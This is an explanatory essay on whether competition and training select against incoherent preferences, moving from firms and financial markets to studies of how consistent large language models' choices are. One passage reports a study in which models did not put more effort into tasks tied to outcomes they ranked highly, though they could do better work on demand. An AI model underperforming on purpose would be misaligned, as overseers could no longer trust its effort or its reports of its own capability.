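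Even when all four conditions hold, some bad rules survive. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, explains Winter's distinction between a firm's rule and the action it takes. Suppose a bakery has fixed costs of $50 a day, and baking *q* loaves costs a further *q*²/200 dollars. At a price of $1 it does best to bake 100 loaves, which cost $100 and sell for $100. A rival that bakes 100 loaves whatever the price does equally well. If the price rises to $1.20, the first bakery switches to 120 loaves and makes $22 a day, while the rival makes $20. At 80 cents, the first loses $18 a day and the rival loses $20. So selection can favor the first bakery only when the price differs from $1, and at these two prices its advantage is only $2 a day.

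Like the second bakery, an agent with circular preferences among minerals it never trades has a faulty rule but behaves as a coherent agent would. Perfect selection would therefore make agents coherent only in the situations they actually meet, as Bales predicted.

Firms also change the market as they grow. If the firms with the best rule expand, they may push up the price of their materials until another rule becomes more profitable. Blume and Easley found that this effect can sometimes let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, a weaker kind of organization could keep out a stronger one if the weaker kind became numerous enough first.

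A firm with market power can gain an advantage over its rivals by giving up profit, which Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* describes as "spiteful" behaviour. Suppose two firms can each make a product for $10 a unit, and the price is $100 minus the number of units they sell between them. If both sell 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900, the most either can earn while the other sells 30. If one firm sells 40 instead, the price drops to $30. That firm then earns $800, but its rival earns only $600 and is more likely to fail. A firm that wants to beat its rival can still have coherent preferences, so this case undermines Friedman's prediction that firms will maximize profit more than a prediction that their preferences will be coherent.

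### Selection for reserves

Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximize expected profit are not the most likely to survive. As Blume and Easley describe the model, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its owners' dividends leaves only a limited amount of money in the business. Suppose it keeps enough to survive four bad years in a row but not five, and one year in five is bad. The chance that any given five years are all bad is 1 in 3,125, but if the firm continues indefinitely, such a run will come eventually. A firm that paid its owners less could build larger reserves and survive it.

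Tokumaru also reports a simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but survived less well than firms that followed simpler rules. The maximizers had chosen nearly the ideal scale for current demand, which left them no margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

If these models are right, selection can favour slack, and slack allowed the washing machine firm to leave its managers' disagreement unresolved. Friedman's mechanism would then preserve some inconsistencies by favouring the firms best able to survive despite them.

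Selection also can't act on a single bad practice separately from the rest of the firm. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that profits and losses go to whole firms. Suppose a retailer's excellent locations make it grow 5 percentage points faster than its rivals, but it loses 1 point because its purchasing department keeps paying to switch suppliers in a circle. The retailer still grows 4 points faster, and the bad practice spreads as it opens new shops. Rivals who try to copy its success may copy the purchasing department too. Winter made this point about firms in 1991, and biologists similarly describe harmful traits as "hitchhiking" on useful ones.

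### Selection for reliability

Researchers in organizational ecology track how many organizations appear, change and disappear. In 1984, two of the field's founders, Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argued that selection favours organizations that resist change. In their theory, as summarized in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991), customers, investors and members want an organization to deliver what it promised and be able to explain how it used its resources. This requires stable goals and standard procedures, which make the organization hard to reorganize. Hannan and Freeman call an organization inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change.

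People may value reliability more than efficiency. Eastern Air Lines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service, so it had to keep reserve aircraft. On June 12, 1961, it used one of them to fly a single passenger because the scheduled flight was full. The extra flight lost money, but the publicity was worth more than the loss.

Selection for reliability would remove some kinds of incoherence. Few customers would rely on the company that AI Impacts imagined, whose three chief executives reverse each other's decisions every week. But an organization can be both predictable and incoherent. Suppose a purchasing department switches from supplier A to supplier C every January, from C to B every May, and from B back to A every September, and pays a fee each time. Its deliveries still arrive on time, and it documents every switch.

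Hannan and Freeman's theory also gives organizations a reason to leave such problems alone. They expected changes to an organization's core, such as its goals, lines of authority or main technology, to make it more likely to fail. Suppose an inconsistency raises a firm's annual risk of failure from 5% to 5.2%, and the reorganization that would remove it adds 3 percentage points to the risk for one year. The firm would have to survive for 15 years before the lower risk offset the risk added by reorganizing. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll later derived a theorem in *The evolution of inertia* (2004) that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time.

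The evidence that change makes organizations more likely to fail is mixed. Kelly and Amburgey followed US airlines from 1962 to 1985, a period that included the industry's deregulation, and found that airlines that had changed strategy more often were no more likely to fail. An earlier study of voluntary organizations found a higher risk of failure after a change of sponsor or service area, but not after a change of goals or structure. Replacing the chief executive lowered the risk. Among savings and loan associations in California, three kinds of core change raised the risk and five didn't. Reorganizing to remove an inconsistency may therefore be quite safe, depending on what has to change.

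### Why old firms fail less often

In many industries, older firms are less likely to fail than younger ones. Daniel Levinthal showed in *Random Walks and Organizational Mortality* (1991) that luck can produce this pattern even if the older firms' methods are no better. In his model, a firm's resources rise and fall at random, and the firm fails when they run out. Firms that have lasted a long time have usually accumulated more resources, so it takes a longer run of bad luck to ruin them.

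Alchian had used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to make a similar point. Two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years perhaps a dozen.

Suppose many pairs of players toss coins, and each pair stops when its scores are level. The number of pairs still playing is inversely proportional to the square root of time. A pair that has played for one year has a 29% chance of stopping within the next year. After ten years the chance is about 5%, and after a hundred years it is 0.5%. The chance falls because one player in an old pair is usually so far ahead that the other needs a long time to catch up, not because old pairs are better at tossing coins. A firm with a large fortune can similarly survive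 for decades with bad methods. A firm that would otherwise break even but loses $1 million a year through incoherence lasts a century if it starts with $100 million, and five years if it starts with $5 million.

Longer selection can even make the survivors worse on average. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each with a skill of either 1 or 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. When extreme luck was much more common than in a bell curve, the share rose at first but then fell back towards its initial 50%.

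Suppose skilled and unskilled firms are equally common and a firm's performance is 2. The firm has an 82% chance of being skilled under the bell curve and a 71% chance under the other distribution. At a performance of 10, the firm is almost certainly skilled under the bell curve, but the chance is only 55% under the other distribution, because enormous luck is a much likelier explanation than one extra point of skill. At 100, the chance under that distribution falls to 50.5%. After many rounds, only firms with extreme results are left, and those results are almost no evidence of skill. This doesn't happen if firms get new luck in every period, because an unskilled firm then has to be lucky repeatedly. Selection works worst when one early success, such as a valuable patent, supports a firm for the rest of its life.

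Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued in *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989) that an organization can perform badly for years without recovering or closing. Its owners want profits, but its workers want their jobs, its suppliers want its orders and local residents want an employer in town. As profits fall, the owners lose interest, and those who still care about the organization mostly want it to stay open. Workers may accept lower wages and suppliers may accept later payment, so it can survive even if no bank or government covers its losses.

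An owner's other options also affect whether a firm closes. Suppose one shopkeeper makes $45,000 a year and could earn $40,000 elsewhere, while another makes $70,000 and could earn $80,000. The second has more reason to close, even though that shop is more profitable. Size may also protect firms from failure. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes William Barnett's finding that large survivors tend to be weaker competitors for this reason.

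### The gap between plants in the same industry

If selection worked quickly, plants making the same product should be about equally productive. In a 2011 review, Chad Syverson reported that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Data errors and differences in input quality explain some of this gap, but as with the concrete plants, the rest is still large enough to hide a small loss from incoherence.

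Most studies of productivity measure output by sales revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated prices from quantities for US plants making 11 simple products, including concrete, plywood, sugar and ice. Plants were less likely to close if they were technically efficient or faced strong demand, but demand mattered more.

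Suppose two plants each use $80 of inputs. One makes 100 tons and sells them for $1 each, because its customers like its service. The other makes 110 tons but has to sell them for 85 cents each. The first plant earns $20 and the second $13.50, so the less efficient plant is safer. It could lose another $5 to inconsistent purchasing and still earn more than its rival. Selection on profitability removes some waste, but a firm with loyal customers can survive more of it than a new firm that has to compete on price.

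### When a small loss becomes visible

How long a small loss stays hidden depends on how much luck affects growth. Suppose incoherence lowers a firm's average growth by 1 percentage point a year, and luck typically moves its growth up or down by 20 points. After *t* years, the firm has lost *t* points to incoherence. Luck grows more slowly, because good and bad years partly cancel, and typically adds up to 20√*t* points. If *d* is the yearly loss and *σ* the yearly luck, the two are equal when:

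*t* = (*σ* / *d*)² = (20 / 1)² = 400 years

After ten years, the firm has lost 10 points through incoherence, but luck has typically moved it by 63. An otherwise identical coherent competitor with its own luck would be ahead in only about 54% of cases after ten years, 64% after 100 years, and 76% after 400 years. A loss of 5 points a year would match the effect of luck after 16 years. In an industry where luck moved growth by only 5 points, a 1-point annual loss would match it after 25 years.

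This calculation follows a single firm. In a large industry, luck averages out, and the incoherent firms' combined market share starts to shrink immediately. If they start with half the market and grow 1 point a year more slowly than the rest, they have about a third of it after 70 years and about 2% after 400. But this assumes that the same firms keep the same inconsistency, which is Winter's second condition. Few firms keep the same managers, products and purchasing rules for 70 years. Identical copies of a computer program could meet the condition more easily, but a single change in prices might affect all the copies at once, so their luck would average out less.

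Selection among US firms may also have weakened. New firms made up about 13% of all firms in a typical year around 1980 and about 8% in the 2010s, although business applications jumped in 2020. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that firms' productivity had become more volatile since the 1980s, but that productive firms expanded less than they used to and unproductive ones shrank less. If the same inefficiency now lowered a firm's growth by half a point instead of 1 point, and luck still moved it by 20, the wait would rise from 400 years to 1,600.

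The wait can be much shorter in a faster environment. The table shows how long the loss takes to match luck if a firm or agent goes through a typical year's gains and losses, including the 20 points of luck, in less time.

| Time taken by a year's worth of gains and losses | Loss of 1 point each time | Loss of 5 points each time |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 400 years | 16 years |
| A week | about 8 years | 16 weeks |
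| A day | 400 days | 16 days |
| An hour | about 17 days | 16 hours |

Checking a slow business's accounts every day doesn't have this effect. One day's loss is 1/365 of the yearly loss, but one day's luck is about 1/19 of the yearly luck, so the loss still takes 400 years to match luck. Speed also doesn't help if the agent rarely meets the offers that expose its incoherence. If it still loses only 1 point a year, but luck now moves its growth by 20 points a week, the loss takes about 20,800 years to match luck.

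## When markets take wealth from agents who decide badly

In a financial market, a trader who bets badly loses money to whoever took the other side, so selection can work without anyone going out of business. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with worse beliefs lose wealth to traders with better ones until they own too little to affect prices. Economists have proved fairly exact conditions under which this happens. But the hypothesis is about wrong beliefs, and an agent with coherent preferences can still have badly wrong beliefs.

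### Two traders and a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Dana believes this, while Eli thinks the coin is fair. Each starts with $100, and in every round they bet all their money on the next flip, dividing it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. In the first round, Dana puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and Eli puts $50 on each. They then split the $200 in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up. If the coin lands heads, Dana has $109.09 and Eli has $90.91. If it lands tails, Dana has $88.89 and Eli has $111.11.

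Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of Dana's wealth to Eli's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

*I* = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

At that rate, Eli's wealth halves relative to Dana's about every 34 rounds. *I*, called relative entropy, measures how far a set of beliefs is from the truth. It is zero only when the beliefs are correct.

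Eli can be ahead for a while by luck, but Dana has an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and a 98% chance after 400. Eli loses only because he is wrong about the coin. His preferences are coherent, since an expected-utility maximizer with his beliefs, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, would divide the money exactly as he does.

The traders' bets also set prices. At first, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, halfway between their beliefs. As Dana's share of the wealth grows, the price approaches 60 cents. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that wealth shares in such a market change exactly as the probabilities of rival theories do under Bayes' rule.

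But the price can settle only on a belief that some trader holds, so if nobody puts heads at 60%, it settles on the closest belief. Two beliefs can also be equally close. By this measure, someone who puts heads at 69.5% is as wrong as Eli, so if these two are the only traders, neither eliminates the other and the price never settles.

### Patience and accuracy

So far Dana and Eli have spent nothing. Suppose instead that Dana saves 95% of her wealth each round and spends the rest, while Eli saves 98%. Each round, Eli's higher saving raises the log of his wealth relative to Dana's by ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031, and his mistaken belief lowers it by 0.020. His wealth relative to hers therefore doubles about every 63 rounds. He ends up with nearly all the wealth, so a ticket for heads costs the same as one for tails even though heads is more likely. Eli needs to save only about 97% to keep pace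 with Dana.

Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index:

*s* = ln *β* − *I*

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient traders. For traders with logarithmic utility, it is also the share of wealth they save.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved for one standard model of an asset market that if some traders have correct expectations and all are equally patient, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy that meets three main conditions:

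1. Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on anything that might happen.
2. The total amount to consume always stays between two fixed positive limits.
3. Every trader maximizes expected utility, added up over time with a constant discount factor.

In such an economy, consumption falls towards zero for every trader whose survival index is below the highest one. Traders' risk aversion affects only how fast this happens. If Dana and Eli save at the same rate but are both five times as risk-averse as in the example, they make smaller bets, and Eli's consumption relative to Dana's halves about every 172 rounds instead of every 34.

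A trader who eventually learns the truth can still see their share of wealth shrink toward zero. Suppose two equally patient traders learn from experience, but one has to estimate two unknown numbers and the other only one. The first learns more slowly and loses money in the meantime. The gap between them never stops growing, but it grows with the square root of time, so the total number of rounds must quadruple for it to double.

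### Mistaken traders who survive

In 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market because they take more risk, which pays more on average. Suppose people can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who bets half their money on heads every round gains 10% a round on average, while someone who bets a fifth gains only 4%. But after ten rounds with six heads and four tails, the first has 71% of their starting money and the second has 122%. The average gain from betting half is high because a few very lucky people win enormous sums.

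De Long and his co-authors accepted that a typical overconfident trader would fall behind, but argued that a lucky few would keep the group's share of wealth growing. Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders, since in any finite group even the luckiest eventually lose. They also object that prices in the model don't respond to what the traders do, so nobody can profit by betting against them. Both objections seem right, although a large group of overconfident traders might increase its share of wealth for a long time before losing it.

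The hypothesis also assumes that traders who have lost nearly everything stop affecting prices. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in 2006 that this needn't be true. A trader with very little wealth can still hold large bets on very unlikely events, and so influence the price of anything that depends on those events.

Their economy can grow without limit, which violates the second condition of the theorem. Suppose the amount available to consume grows by 5% a round, and Dana and Eli are equally patient. Dana has logarithmic utility, but Eli's utility is the square root of what he consumes, which makes him more willing to wait for a larger amount later. By Blume and Easley's formula, this willingness gives him an advantage of ½ × ln 1.05, or 0.024, each round, which is more than the 0.020 he loses through his mistake. He takes over the economy, although he wouldn't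 if they had the same utility function.

Incomplete markets can protect a mistaken trader even more directly. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which always doubles their money. One trader knows this and saves a quarter of their wealth each round. The other expects the asset to triple their money and saves three eighths. Both get the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half relative to the accurate trader's every round. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of the combined total after ten rounds. If they could also bet on the asset's return, the accurate trader could win the optimist's money. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but Coury and Sciubba (2012) found more generally that incomplete markets let a range of beliefs survive, including some that never converge to the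 truth.

The third condition matters too. Under the standard theory, someone who strongly dislikes risk must also strongly dislike consumption that varies from year to year. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied preferences that separate the two attitudes. People with these preferences might pay to hear the result of a gamble early even if they couldn't act on the news. Expected utility theory rules this out if they care only about what they consume.

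A lecture on this work, QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, gives formulas for how fast each trader's wealth grows when they have almost none left. Suppose an economy's annual growth typically varies by 2 percentage points. One trader knows the average growth rate, and the other overestimates it by 1 point. Both have a relative risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5, which means they are fairly willing to postpone consumption for a higher return.

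| Who has almost nothing left | Yearly advantage from investments | Yearly advantage from saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimist | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |
| The accurate trader | 1.5 points | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |

When either trader's share of wealth gets close to zero, that trader's wealth grows faster than the other's, so both survive. The optimist recovers mostly by saving more, because she expects high returns, while the accurate trader recovers mostly by betting against prices distorted by the optimist's mistake.

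Borovička found that mistaken traders survive or even dominate for a broad range of plausible preferences. But *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (2011) departs from the standard theory in a different way, by making traders' preferences depend on habit, and finds that the market selection hypothesis still largely holds.

### Traders who don't maximize expected utility

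These theorems can't show that markets eliminate incoherent preferences, because nearly every trader in them maximizes expected utility. Even Borovička's traders have complete and transitive preferences. Research that drops the expected-utility assumption altogether mostly concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

Suppose Farah thinks a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 70%, and judges every bet by its worst case. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to her, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 30 cents, so she would rather have 45 cents than either ticket. But if someone rolls a fair die to give her one ticket or the other with equal odds, she has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the coin's bias. That is worth 50 cents to her, so she prefers it to the 45 cents. This violates independence, which implies that if the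 45 cents is better than each ticket, it is also better than a random choice between them.

Blume and Easley describe a 2008 study by Scott Condie of traders like Farah. She would bet on heads only if the heads ticket cost less than 40 cents, and on tails only if it cost more than 70 cents, so she doesn't bet at Dana's price of 60 cents. If total wealth doesn't depend on the coin, she can hold equal numbers of both tickets and survive indefinitely without affecting prices. Her incoherent preferences cost her no money because they keep her out of the market.

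Farah isn't safe if total wealth depends on the coin, because someone then has to bear that risk. If Farah leaves all the risk to Dana, Dana earns a return for bearing it, and her wealth grows faster than Farah's. If Farah bears some of it, she behaves like a trader with wrong beliefs and loses the same way Eli does.

A milder form of ambiguity aversion can reverse this result. *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2014) studies traders who give more weight to bad cases but don't consider only the worst one. When these traders can't insure themselves fully, they act as if they had wrong beliefs and were more or less patient than they are. If they act more patient, this can outweigh the effect of the wrong beliefs, as Eli's higher savings did.

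Beker's *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* gives the conditions under which ambiguity-averse traders, whose preferences are incoherent, drive out coherent traders who maximize expected utility and have correct beliefs. Total wealth must be risky, and the first group's aversion to ambiguity must decrease as they become better off. Their "prudence", roughly the strength of their motive to save against ambiguity, must also be more than twice their aversion.

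It is hard to say how many people would qualify. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) reports that about 40% of experimental subjects had ambiguity aversion that decreases in this way, but they would also have to meet the condition on prudence.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, is another departure from the standard theory. Easley and Yang (2015), in *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices*, found that loss-averse investors' share of wealth falls toward zero if their portfolios are further than their rivals' from what an investor with logarithmic utility would hold. This can happen slowly, but they lose their influence on prices sooner.

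None of this work deals directly with circular preferences. But a market rewards traders only for what they do, whatever their reasons. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) therefore describes survival in terms of "effective" patience and beliefs, which come from how traders divide their consumption over time and between possible outcomes.

Blume and Easley had gone further in 1992 by studying rules for saving and investing, regardless of the preferences behind them. The winning rule is to save at least as much as anyone else and divide the money according to the true probabilities. A trader who did this out of habit would win just as surely as Dana, even if their preferences among fruit or contracts were circular. A coherent trader with a different rule can lose to someone whose rule no rational person would choose. Suppose a cautious investor knows the coin's bias but puts only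 55% of her money on heads. If she saves no more than her rivals, she falls behind anyone who always puts 60% on heads because 60 is their lucky number.

Incoherence affects this kind of selection only if it changes how much a trader saves or earns. If Dana lost 1% of her wealth to a money pump every round, her survival index would fall by about 0.01. She would still gain on Eli, but her wealth would halve every 69 rounds relative to that of an equally patient and accurate trader who avoided the loss. But it isn't clear who would take that 1%. In a market where everyone can trade freely at the same prices, a trader who swaps three assets in a circle ends up with what she started with. Laibson and Yariv's theorem implies similar protection for consumers whose preferences change over time. The loss would have to come from trading fees or from someone who could charge her a different price.

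### What a large fortune buys

If Eli is much richer than Dana at the start, he stays ahead for longer. Write *E* for his wealth and *D* for hers. When they save at the same rate, luck averages out and:

ln(*E*ₜ/*D*ₜ) ≈ ln(*E*₀/*D*₀) − 0.020 *t*

His starting advantage enters the formula once, while the second term grows in every round, so it eventually outweighs any fortune.

| Eli's starting wealth as a multiple of Dana's | Rounds until she typically catches up |
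|---|---|
| 2 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 343 |
| 1,000,000 | 686 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,029 |

Doubling his fortune gains him only another 34 rounds, because his bets, and so his losses, grow with it. A thousandfold advantage lasts more than three centuries if he bets once a year, but about two weeks if he bets once an hour.

Eli can still get richer. If total wealth grows by 3% a round and both traders have logarithmic utility, his wealth typically grows by about 1% a round even after Dana owns nearly everything.

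A fortune can protect an agent permanently if the agent's losses stay the same size. Suppose Eli learns the coin's true bias, so that he and Dana both earn 1% a round, but he has a circular preference that costs him $1 every round. At that rate of return, losing $1 a round forever is equivalent to losing $100 at the start. If he starts with $80, he earns less than he loses and eventually runs out of money. If he starts with $100 million, he keeps almost the same share of the wealth forever, and selection never removes his circular preference.

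## How consistent AI systems are and what training selects for

With $100 million, Eli could keep his circular preference indefinitely, but it isn't obvious that AI agents have circular preferences. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Researchers have tested how consistent these models are, mostly by asking them questions and less often by watching what they do.

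### Choosing between two outcomes

Chen and co-authors found in 2023 that ChatGPT's budgeting decisions were more coherent than people's in several domains, according to Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made each model choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders and then looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then:

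P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x*'s average utility is 1 point higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted a single set of utilities better. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The argument about AI predicts this trend, but the trend appeared without anyone running money pumps on these models.

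The 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1% rate of circular preferences would still leave about 207,000 circular sets. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

One kind of inconsistency even grew with scale. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting better, meaning they discounted the first months of waiting more steeply than later ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the wait in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. But if both payments are a year further away, it values them at $455 and $479 and prefers the larger one. It will switch to the smaller payment as the date approaches,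 and a single trader could charge it for the switch, as in Laibson's example.

Critics of the study pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affects a model's choice more than their content does. If a model always picks the second option, averaging its choices across both orders makes it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that an indifferent person might also always answer "A". Averaging is reasonable for estimating a ranking, but a purchasing agent usually sees its offers in only one order. If the agent always favoured the second of two similar suppliers, a broker could list the agent's current supplier first every time and charge a small fee for each switch.

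Order effects can be severe in small models. Reusens and colleagues asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user, and had to drop four smaller models. These models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some of their choices implied that they preferred higher prices.

### Asking the same thing in two ways

Even a model that ranks everything consistently may give inconsistent answers about how much things are worth. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the customer would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between that offer and another.

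Suppose a model says a customer would pay up to $180 for room X and $260 for room Y. If X costs $100 and Y costs $150, the customer gains $80 from X and $110 from Y. The model should say that Y could cost $30 more before the customer stopped preferring it. If it instead says that Y would have to be $10 cheaper for the customer to choose it, it contradicts its own valuations, which imply that the customer already prefers Y.

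Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, then looked for the single set of values that best fitted all the answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the price, and the number of comparisons, out of 48, in which the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
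|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

No model's answers fit a single utility function. Qwen showed only one reversal, but this is weak evidence of consistency because it also had the largest error on hotels. Its answers may have varied too much for 15 repetitions to establish more reversals.

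These reversals resemble those of the people who preferred to play one bet but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so the models may be no less consistent than the customers they represent. The models were estimating someone else's preferences rather than reporting their own, though that makes little difference to a customer whose agent books the wrong room.

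Irrelevant details can also change what a model buys. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose a premium product 36% more often when paying with a gift card than when paying from a checking account. A shop might therefore sell such an agent more expensive goods by issuing refunds as gift cards.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in specific cases. For example, they asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether an autonomous car should swerve to do so. On average, the rate at which a model favoured a principle differed between the general and specific questions by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. In one pair, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money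 when choosing partners, and the specific one has the model choose a partner while playing Peter, who earns $80,000. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still give Peter different tastes.

### Preferences that don't affect behaviour

An inconsistency costs an agent money only if it affects what the agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

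Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since they produced the better piece 76.8% of the time when told to make the greatest possible effort. If a model valued the outcomes as its answers implied, and gave up nothing it cared about by working harder, holding back was a dominated strategy. It seems more likely that the ranking describes how the models answer questions about outcomes and has little influence on their work.

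Other evidence is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted at a task for different lengths of time depending on who would receive the donation it earned.

A consistent ranking of options such as kayaks and poverty rates is weak evidence that an agent will spend money coherently. Cyclic preferences that appear only in a questionnaire lose an agent no resources, so competition would not select against them.

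### Errors that vary from run to run

An agent with coherent preferences can still waste money if its estimates vary randomly. Suppose a purchasing agent compares two suppliers every week, and its estimates vary so much that it is equally likely to favour either. It will switch about 26 times a year, which costs about $520 if each switch costs $20.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of variation. They gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average:

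error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers first called the second quantity "incoherence" and changed the name after critics complained. The quantity doesn't measure whether preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. If the academic with three contracts pays the dean the same $60 every time, the error is all bias and the error-incoherence is zero, even though the preferences are circular. An agent with coherent preferences could score close to 1 if it made different arithmetic mistakes each time.

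The measure also doesn't show how well a model performs. Suppose one model has a bias² of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02, which gives it an error-incoherence of 20%. A better model with a bias² of 0.002 and a variance of 0.008 would have an error-incoherence of 80%, but its total error would be a tenth as large.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size. These models were current in summer 2025, and newer ones may have less error from both bias and variance.

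*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the results are also consistent with an explanation unrelated to the models tested, such as harder questions causing more mistakes of every kind. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though accuracy was almost the same, so difficulty can't explain the whole pattern.

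When researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. An agent with plenty of computing power could compare its suppliers 25 times and average the results before deciding whether to switch. Averaging works less well once the agent has started acting, because it often can't undo a step and try again.

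### What pretraining rewards

Training might make models more consistent even if no one tries to exploit them. In pretraining, the first stage, a model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text. Its penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word.

Suppose half of all writers say they prefer coffee and half say tea, and the text gives no clue about which kind of writer comes next. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, compared with 2.31 for a model that gives coffee 99% and tea 1%. Pretraining therefore penalizes a steady preference for coffee, because the model has to predict text from people who disagree.

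Pretraining can give a model circular preferences even when every writer it learns from is consistent. If a model learned from Alice, Bob and Carol and matched how often they prefer one plan to another, it would favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each with a probability of two thirds. Gu and colleagues also expect models to pick up human inconsistencies from their training text.

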